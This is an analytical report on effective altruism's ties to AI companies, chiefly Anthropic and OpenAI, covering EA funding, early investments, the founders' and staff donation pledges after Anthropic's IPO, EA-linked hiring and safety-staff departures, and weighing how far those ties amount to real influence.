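# Effective altruism's influence over AI companies and over government AI policy

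## What effective altruism is, and how to tell influence from presence

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and time do the most good. It began in the late 2000s as a way of choosing between charities. Part of the movement now believes advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People with ties to EA have helped found, fund, staff and oversee some of the companies that build it, and have tried to shape the laws that govern those companies. Observers disagree sharply about how much this has changed what companies and governments do.

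The movement's usual starting point is "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. As Mounk retells the argument in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, a podcast interview, someone in an expensive suit walks past a pond where a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he should save the child, even though it would ruin the suit. Singer then asks why it should matter that another child, whom the same money could save, is far away. If distance makes no moral difference, people in rich countries ought to give up much more than they do. MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, adds that donors should compare charities as carefully as investors compare companies. He thinks that much is uncontroversial, and that the real disputes are over which causes, charities and careers are best.

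Two organisations put the idea into practice. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities (the "10% pledge"). Both organisations began with global poverty. In his 2026 essay *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites GiveWell's estimate that gifts to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

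Effective altruists came to AI through a concern with catastrophes that could cause human extinction, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some reasoned that extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have lived later. If a trillion people could live in the future, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. Longtermism is the view that such effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what people do now. Much of the specific worry about AI came from the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. An AFP explainer in The Standard describes the rationalist and effective altruist movements as overlapping heavily in both membership and ideas.

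The reasoning has critics, including some who are sympathetic to EA. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, which the Hindustan Times reprinted from The Economist, objects that nobody can estimate quantities like these with any confidence, and that in a crude calculation even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. Singer has often complained that some in EA pay too much attention to extinction by AI. But he also thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question, and if he is right, one can worry about it without accepting longtermism.

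The largest donors behind EA's work on AI are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who set up the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky also co-founded, came to decide where the foundation's money should go, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* is a useful guide to these connections, though Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the outlet discloses. Another major donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped giving in 2022 when his exchange, FTX, collapsed. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. His downfall made the EA label a liability, and fewer people have wanted to use it since.

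### How adherents divide over causes

EA covers more than AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. The best evidence is the movement's own 2024 survey, in which about 1,850 people rated causes. Some 35% called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. About 70% put each at or near the top, which means many people rated both highly. On average, respondents would give about 37% of EA's resources to people alive today, 35% to longtermist causes (including catastrophic risks) and 24% to animals.

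On average, respondents would spend 61% of a budget on present suffering, if the shares for people and animals are added together as Singer does, and 35% on the long term. Singer reports these figures as percentages of respondents, but most respondents wanted to split the money.

The movement's even division between causes is recent, and it varies with how involved people are. Global health led clearly in the early surveys, as Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* recounts, and AI risk has since drawn level. People who described themselves as highly involved gave longtermist causes 39% of the budget and present-day human causes 30%, while the less involved gave them 30% and 46%. People who make careers in EA organisations are probably more like the highly involved group. The survey also predates the 2026 alarms about AI. Singer believes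 concern rose after them, both inside and outside the movement.

AI safety currently gets the most emphasis in effective altruism, but global health and development has for many years received much more money, according to Zachary Robinson in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it.

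### The companies, and the trouble with affiliation

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Elon Musk's xAI; and Meta. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many EA adherents have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety, because they believe AI could do great good and great harm.

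Effective altruists are spread unevenly across AI companies. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, by Transformer's count. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form companies choose to balance financial and social goals (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former vice president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president.

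Dario Amodei also best illustrates why affiliation is hard to determine. He signed the 10% pledge in 2010, as a graduate student, and is still number 43 on the register. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, counts at least 50 signers among Anthropic's current and former employees, executives and investors. Yet Amodei now says he is not part of the movement. His sister told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and has since compared the relationship to sharing some of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

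The Amodeis' denials may reflect a sincere change of mind, a narrow point about labels, or reputation management after FTX. Public evidence does not settle which. EA has no membership roll to check the denials against, and no leader or spokesperson who could say who belongs. This report therefore uses "EA-affiliated" for a person or body with a documented tie to the movement through funding, employment, a signed pledge or a self-description. The term does not imply that they take orders from anyone.

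Different ties to effective altruism are evidence of different things. A signed pledge is a promise to donate part of one's income. In an interview quoted by Turing Post, Daniela Amodei recalled that her brother was an early admirer of GiveWell, in 2007 or 2008, and that the two of them gave small sums to causes like malaria prevention. This is good evidence that the Amodeis took EA's ideas about charity seriously when they were young, but poor evidence about why Anthropic adopts a given AI policy nearly two decades later.

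Karnofsky's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on what he calls himself. He co-founded two of EA's central institutions, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff to work on safety strategy, as Fortune (2025) reported. He is also Daniela Amodei's husband and was once Dario Amodei's roommate. It is reasonable to conclude from his career that someone steeped in EA works on safety at the company. The family connection shows that he has had ample opportunity to talk to the people in charge, but not who has persuaded whom.

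Hostile readers often ignore the difference between influence and presence. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a political adviser to President Trump that circulated in the White House in September 2026. The memo lists the Amodeis and Karnofsky under the heading "The Anthropic knot", as though their ties proved control. Nor does an executive's disowning the EA label prove that EA has no influence, because the colleagues, donors and ideas that came through EA are still there. Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

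Another difficulty is that people outside EA also fear AI. Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in the 1950s. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk joined Amodei in calling for slower development. Counting the EA-affiliated people at a company can't show whether they made it cautious or applied because it already seemed cautious.

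### Four levels of influence

It helps to separate four things that people tend to run together when they speak of EA's influence. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before:

- Presence: EA-affiliated people work in the institution, or EA-affiliated donors pay for part of it. Staff lists, pledges and grant records are enough to establish this.
- Access: decision-makers hear them. The evidence is meetings, commissioned advice, or a part in drafting.
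- Formal power: they can vote, appoint, veto or dismiss. Here one needs charters, board seats or legal authority.
- A changed decision: the institution acted differently from how it otherwise would have. This requires some evidence about the path not taken, such as an earlier plan, a close vote, or a choice that went against the institution's other interests.

The order reflects how hard each is to prove, and a case need not pass through every step. For example, an adviser may change a decision without having a vote, and a trustee who has a veto may never use it.

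Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, shows how the levels can differ. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 on February 24. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

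Karnofsky's presence and access are both easy to establish. He had worked at Anthropic for about a year, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance, names him as leading the new version's development. He has written that he takes significant responsibility for the change and had pushed for it for about a year, which means he must have started soon after he arrived.

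Leading a draft is different from having a formal vote on it. Karnofsky joined as a member of technical staff, and neither that title nor his marriage to the company's president gives him a veto. Neither his own account nor GovAI's mentions one.

There is a decent case that Karnofsky changed the decision, since he argued for a new approach, took charge of the drafting, and the company adopted the approach he had argued for. But Anthropic had reasons of its own. It argued that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while rivals did not, less responsible developers would take the lead. It also said that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause. Both reasons would have applied without Karnofsky, and Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change. The company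 had revised the document before, too; the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a second version from October 2024, before he joined. He probably shaped the content and perhaps the timing of the change, but there is little evidence that Anthropic would otherwise have kept its old commitments. Internal drafts or minutes from before 2025 could alter that judgement.

The direction of the change is awkward for both EA's admirers and its enemies. If Karnofsky's influence was decisive, an EA-affiliated person loosened a commitment that many people worried about AI had valued. He expected some of them to be upset. So the claim that EA influenced the company needs separate evidence from the claim that the company became more cautious.

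Two broader claims still need to be tested by the same standard. The first is that EA has real influence over some AI companies. Supporting it would take cases of formal power or changed decisions, not just a long list of sympathetic employees. The second is that EA is weaker in legislative politics, where a bill needs majorities and a signature from people who mostly owe the movement nothing. The evidence for that claim has to be which provisions became law and which candidates won, rather than counts of advisers and donations.

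## Money: grants, early investments and the founders' pledges

Money has passed between effective altruists and AI companies in three ways. A foundation at the centre of the movement made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Rich individuals, several with ties to EA, bought shares in Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, when it was very small. Money now looks likely to flow the other way, because Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to give away far more than the movement ever put in. Each arrangement gave the payer a different kind of leverage, and in some cases hardly any.

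### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In early 2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly did technical research, approached Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) about funding for safety work. Open Philanthropy proposed giving OpenAI $30 million over three years and taking a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the money as general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including making its models more capable.

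The foundation mainly wanted influence over OpenAI, and wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from whatever the money paid for. Karnofsky, then the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. When Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky among the remaining directors.

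Open Philanthropy made the grant because it thought that, if AI transformed society within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also hoped that working with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and help Open Philanthropy get to know the best researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to fit its criteria at the time.

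Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, questioned the price, counting the grant as larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was still too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. The foundation lends this some support in its own account, where it mentions that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources. An organisation that can manage without a donor's money has little reason to obey the donor, though it may still value the donor's reputation.

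Karnofsky could have got a hearing at OpenAI without the grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed his ties to the Amodeis, and that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were advising the foundation. The grant added formal power by giving him a vote. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, which is the right question but can't be answered from the terms of a grant.

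### Early shares in Anthropic

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of AI, led the round. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) names the other investors as Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave of Infotech, and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research. Schmidt's investment shows that even at the start Anthropic could interest investors from outside the movement.

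Bankman-Fried led the next round, in 2022. Two of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center, according to Anthropic. FTX invested $500 million, four times the entire first round, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, citing the Wall Street Journal's bankruptcy service. For a while, then, people with ties to EA had supplied most of Anthropic's capital.

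Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and Moskovitz got few powers in return for their investments in Anthropic. Amodei has since said that Bankman-Fried received non-voting shares and no board seat. Less is publicly known about the terms for Tallinn and Moskovitz. Stockholders' votes could matter in at least one way. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which draws on the company's charter, a very large majority of stockholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, without the trustees' consent. A minority investor could have joined such a majority but could not have made the change alone.

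When FTX collapsed, its Anthropic shares passed to administrators responsible for repaying creditors. In early 2024, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, a judge approved a sale of the stake, by then about 7.8% of Anthropic. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reports from court documents that the estate sold 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its stake, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company that Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor.

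At about $30 a share, the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Creditors did well, while charities got nothing and might have missed a great deal. Later share issues would have diluted the stake, but even 2% of Anthropic would have been worth about $30 billion at its 2026 listing price.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Tallinn is still an investor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic named outside shareholders only if they owned at least 5% or were selling shares. The only large ones it disclosed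 were Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, so Tallinn and the nonprofit presumably each own less than 5%.

Later corporate investments were much larger. In September 2023 Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, eight times FTX's contribution. Anthropic had raised more than $129 billion before it listed, according to the trading firm IG (2026), including $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. The $124 million round and FTX's $500 million together make up less than 0.5% of that total. After the listing, Amazon was due to own about 14.7% of the company and Alphabet about 13.7%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Amazon's stake would be worth roughly $220 billion.

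Amazon and Google did not get control of Anthropic for their billions either. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's contract caps its stake at 15%, and Amazon owns a class of stock with no votes. The founders hold most of the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report, described a single special share that carries 50.1% of the voting power over matters such as the election of some directors. The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote that share. Amazon and Google do have leverage as suppliers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing with partners that include both companies.

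Early money can matter more than its share of the total suggests, because a company has to survive its first years before it can raise $65 billion. How much difference it made to Anthropic depends on who else would have invested. Schmidt was already investing in 2021, and by late 2023 Amazon and Google were promising billions. Anthropic would probably have found other backers, perhaps more slowly and on worse terms. The best-supported effect of EA-linked investment is therefore on the timing and scale of Anthropic's start. There is much less reason to think that the investors influenced how the company was run afterwards.

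### What the founders' pledge is worth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give 80% of their stakes in the company to charity. Amodei first made the pledge public in a January 2026 essay, in which he argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. The company repeated the pledge in its October prospectus. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune, the prospectus describes the commitment as voluntary and revocable, with no fixed dates or recipients.

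Each founder's pledge is worth 80% of the value of their stake in the company. The best available figures in March 2026 were a Forbes estimate that each founder held roughly 1.8% and a company valuation of $380 billion. On those figures, each stake was worth $6.84 billion and each pledge about $5.5 billion, or about $38 billion for all seven founders. Transformer did the same calculation with slightly different rounding and got $37.8 billion.

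By November the prospectus had replaced the estimate with exact share counts. Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder held about 239 million shares after small sales in the initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of stock to the public. The 3.2% stake the report gives for each founder is a share of Class A stock only, the ordinary voting shares. Amazon and others own a lot of non-voting stock worth the same per share, so each founder owns about 1.3% of the whole company. Multiplying 3.2% by the full valuation would give more than twice the pledge's actual value.

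A holding of 239 million shares is worth about $19.8 billion at the IPO price of $83, and 80% of that is $15.9 billion. Seven pledges of that size total about $111 billion. The Associated Press puts the total at $112 billion, which matches a calculation based on the shares the founders held before they sold any. The founders' percentage stakes had shrunk since March, but the company's valuation had roughly quadrupled.

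Anthropic's share price has moved a lot since. It closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, 19 November (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), and at $81.91 five days later (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). The table compares the pledge's value at each price with the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to its causes since 2014, according to the Associated Press.

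| Basis | Pledge per founder | All seven founders | Multiple of Coefficient Giving's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 estimate | $5.5 billion | $38 billion | about 5 |
| IPO price, $83 | $15.9 billion | $111 billion | about 14 |
| First day's close, $97.17 | $18.6 billion | $130 billion | about 16 |
| Close on 24 November, $81.91 | $15.7 billion | $110 billion | about 14 |

In March, Transformer called the pledge nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history, which implies that Coefficient had given about $4 billion. The higher figure is more recent and may count money differently. By either figure, the founders have pledged several times more than the movement's largest funder has ever given.

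Very little of this is cash yet. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO, 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million. Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the IPO price, that belong to donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time, so he has probably already given these shares away. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

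The founders would lose little of their control by giving the money away. World Journal explains that a founder keeps a say over the special share by holding on to 2% of the Class A stock he or she owned at the listing. All seven could give well beyond the pledge and still keep their majority of the votes.

Not all of the money is going to EA causes. The founders have promised to give to charity, but nobody has said that GiveWell or anyone else must approve their choice of charities. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of them would donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. Daniela Amodei has talked about disease research and about spreading the prosperity that AI creates. Still, if only a tenth of the pledge reached organisations connected to EA, they would receive about $11 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in its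 lifetime.

### Employees' shares and the company's match

Anthropic's employees may matter as much to the movement as the company's founders. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. Some insiders could sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading after the IPO, with more shares released after earnings announcements, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027.

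Anthropic has agreed to add three shares for every one that longer-serving employees donate, and to match newer employees' gifts one for one. The company had set aside more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before the end of September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Employees choose the charities, and TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to organisations linked to EA and AI safety research.

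The third source of money is Anthropic itself, which has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth around $80 billion at $95 a share. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. It should not be counted as the movement's money, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. That also means it need not pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, as a foundation must. Anthropic has also said the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, Boston 25 News reported in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That rule does not cover founders or employees who spend their own money.

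### Who now depends on whom

OpenAI could have managed without Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, but Anthropic would have struggled to replace Bankman-Fried's $500 million in 2022. By late 2026, Anthropic did not need money from effective altruists, and many effective altruist charities were planning for donations from its shareholders.

Some of those plans are already costing money. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected far more funding for such work in future. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has raised investment to supply cheap mobile phones so that it can reach more people when donations grow. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that if a lot of money is about to arrive, a dollar from an individual donor does more good now than later, so he would probably adjust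 his own giving to match.

Anyone in the movement who plans around a young donor's paper wealth will think of FTX. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund promised grants that never came, and the bankruptcy administrators demanded the return of some that had been paid. Kaufman thinks Anthropic's case is safer, because employees earned their stock legitimately and nobody could reclaim their gifts even if the AI industry collapsed. That seems right about money charities have already received, but the money they are expecting still depends on the share price. Between the opening trade on 19 November, at $111.50, and the close on 24 November, the value of the founders' pledge fell by about $40 billion, or five times everything Coefficient Giving has directed.

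The dependence is especially awkward for charities that want AI to slow down. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, told The Straits Times that slower construction of data centres could hurt Anthropic's development, revenue and valuation. A successful campaign to slow the industry could therefore shrink the fortunes that AI safety charities hope will fund them.

Critics inside the movement predict that donors with Anthropic stock will avoid funding groups that criticise the company. One commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, expected them to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and to favour charities whose work suits the industry. Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that little of the money will reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. Holly Elmore,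 who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Anthropic's staff would probably pass over PauseAI even if they owned no shares, because people who believe nobody should be building frontier AI rarely take jobs there. Karnofsky has publicly argued for approaches that get companies to reduce risks without slowing them down, which some critics call motivated reasoning. He may well be sincere, but the result is the same for a group that campaigns for a pause. Charities can also adapt without anyone asking them to. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". This could affect the groups that might one day review Anthropic's safety claims, since Karnofsky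 has acknowledged that employees could become major donors to them.

There are decent replies to Elmore's accusation. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor got most of their money from Facebook stock, and were funding AI safety before Anthropic existed. They may simply think that campaigns for a pause are a poor use of money, and the accusation does not show otherwise. Moskovitz and Tuna have also given up any personal profit from Anthropic, although the nonprofit that now owns the shares will have more to spend if the price rises. A donor who sells Anthropic stock and puts the proceeds elsewhere no longer loses money when the company does badly, though the donor's old friendships and convictions will remain.

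Having many donors may also help. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they need not agree about charity. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play a large part. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, does not expect his organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". But thousands of donors who work at one company and hold its shares are less independent of each other than thousands of strangers. This hardly matters for malaria or animal welfare charities, which have no quarrel with Anthropic, but it matters a good deal for groups that want the company to stop.

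Kaufman's reasoning about when to give suggests a partial remedy. If Anthropic's employees pay for the AI safety research they approve of, donors without a stake in the company can fund the groups those employees avoid. Finding enough such donors is difficult because Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety, both invested in Anthropic's first round.

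## Staff: hiring, open letters and resignations

AI companies can now raise billions from ordinary investors, but they still compete for a small pool of skilled researchers. Effective altruists have spent more than a decade persuading talented people to work on AI safety, and many of those people have joined these companies. Outsiders usually have trouble seeing what they get their employers to do, because most arguments between staff and managers stay private. The summer of 2026 was an exception. Within two months, more than a thousand employees signed a public letter, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and became briefly famous, and Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down.

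### Routes into the companies

80,000 Hours, a charity that MacAskill co-founded, gives free advice on choosing a career that does a lot of good. For years it has put AI at or near the top of its list of problems to work on, and it continued to recommend jobs at Anthropic after the company moved from research into selling its models. People who need training first can apply to programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Some of the mentors work at AI companies, so a good project can also show a potential employer how well a participant works.

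Companies also recruit at EA conferences. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for the February 2026 conference in San Francisco, and three of them were recruiters, according to Transformer. Many who arrive by these routes join safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them do what people intend. Some get jobs that shape the product. Amanda Askell, who has signed the 10% pledge, wrote the principles of behaviour for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026).

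The importance of these routes is easy to overstate, because AI companies want people who are very good at mathematics and programming, and such people might well have been hired without a charity's help. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, as a schoolboy and later mixed with rationalists in London. But Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he entered the industry through a six-month OpenAI residency for people who had never worked in AI. OpenAI was hiring for mathematical ability, and Coxon had been on Britain's six-person team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, three of whose members went on to work for AI companies.

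### How many effective altruists work at each company

The Wall Street Journal counted at least 50 pledge signers with ties to Anthropic. The Financial Times puts the number at more than 60 current and former staff, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

If all 60 signers still worked at Anthropic, they would make up 1.1% of its roughly 5,300 employees, and 50 would make up 0.9%. The real share must be lower, because both counts include people who have left. But many people who take EA seriously never sign anything. About half of Anthropic's staff use its programme for matching charitable gifts, but this is weak evidence of support for EA, since anyone who gives to charity would want such a generous match.

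About 11,500 people have signed the pledge, and roughly one in 200 of them has worked at Anthropic. Those signers are concentrated at the top of the company. Two co-founders besides Dario Amodei have signed: Tom Brown, who runs computing infrastructure, and Jack Clark. So has Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also names Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, and Coxon himself, though no other report confirms that Coxon signed. The one per cent figure therefore understates how often EA-affiliated people are present when the company makes decisions.

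The share was probably much larger when Anthropic was small. Infobae reports that many early employees thought developing AI safely was the most important thing they could do with their careers. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an EA Forum post criticising the company for playing down its ties to the movement, says many early and senior staff identified as effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations. It adds that Anthropic hired someone to lead work on the welfare of AI models, which few people outside EA circles took seriously at the time. Early employees tend to choose later ones, so their views can remain common among staff even after they are no longer the majority.

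The newspapers' counts cover only Anthropic, but the conference registrations allow a rough comparison with its rivals. Anthropic had 30 registrations, more than double the total for its four main rivals combined, although they employ far more people. Those 30 were about 0.6% of Anthropic's late-2026 workforce and a somewhat larger share of its smaller February workforce. The comparison is a little unfair to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and it includes people who attended to recruit, but neither problem explains the gap.

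### The dispute over working at AI companies

Effective altruists disagree about whether sending people to these companies makes AI safer. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how people build AI, so careful people should be among the builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

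If he is right, EA influences companies that employ hardly any effective altruists, because it has increased the number of good candidates who care about safety. But the evidence is his own recollection, and candidates have a reason to flatter. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some of them cite the practice to seem a good cultural fit. He also points out that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to run its race to the top, and thinks this isn't worth doing if the "top" is still not safe enough.

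Critics inside the movement also make a historical argument. Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders helped write a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The finding gave every competitor reason to expect that spending more would produce better models. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to grow the models more gradually, but Amodei insisted and OpenAI's leaders backed him.

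Amodei had safety reasons. He wanted a model that could discuss human values well enough for people to correct it, and he thought a lead over other developers would leave time to make the technology safe before releasing it. He and his colleagues also expected someone else to build such models soon anyway. Hao disputes that expectation. By her account, Google's leaders turned down proposals to invest much more in language models until ChatGPT frightened them, and Chinese investors waited too.

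Amodei's role in OpenAI's rapid scaling is one of the better-documented cases of an EA-affiliated person changing what a company did, because there was a rival plan that some people favoured. It made AI advance faster, though by how much is guesswork. Critics suggest a few years, but Google had invented the underlying design and had researchers pressing for bigger models. Altman also had his own reasons to be ambitious, so OpenAI might have scaled up quickly without Amodei.

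An employee's work matters as much as his or her beliefs. Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and code. He carried on after a friend tried to persuade him that this work was dangerous for the world. An employee who improves pretraining makes the next model more capable, whether or not he worries about the danger. The argument for joining an AI company is much stronger for someone who tests models or who might refuse to approve one.

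### Safety staff leave OpenAI

OpenAI's safety staff are known mostly for leaving. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic left around the end of 2020 after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, six months after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. OpenAI dissolved their team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

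A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection against retaliation. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Robins-Early counted 13 signers, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*.

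Each of these departures hurt OpenAI in some way, and some gave Anthropic an experienced researcher. They also help explain why effective altruists are spread so unevenly across AI companies. People who worry about AI have gathered at Anthropic, which already shared their worries, leaving fewer to object at the other companies. Coxon himself left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

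### The Hugging Face incident and the staff letter

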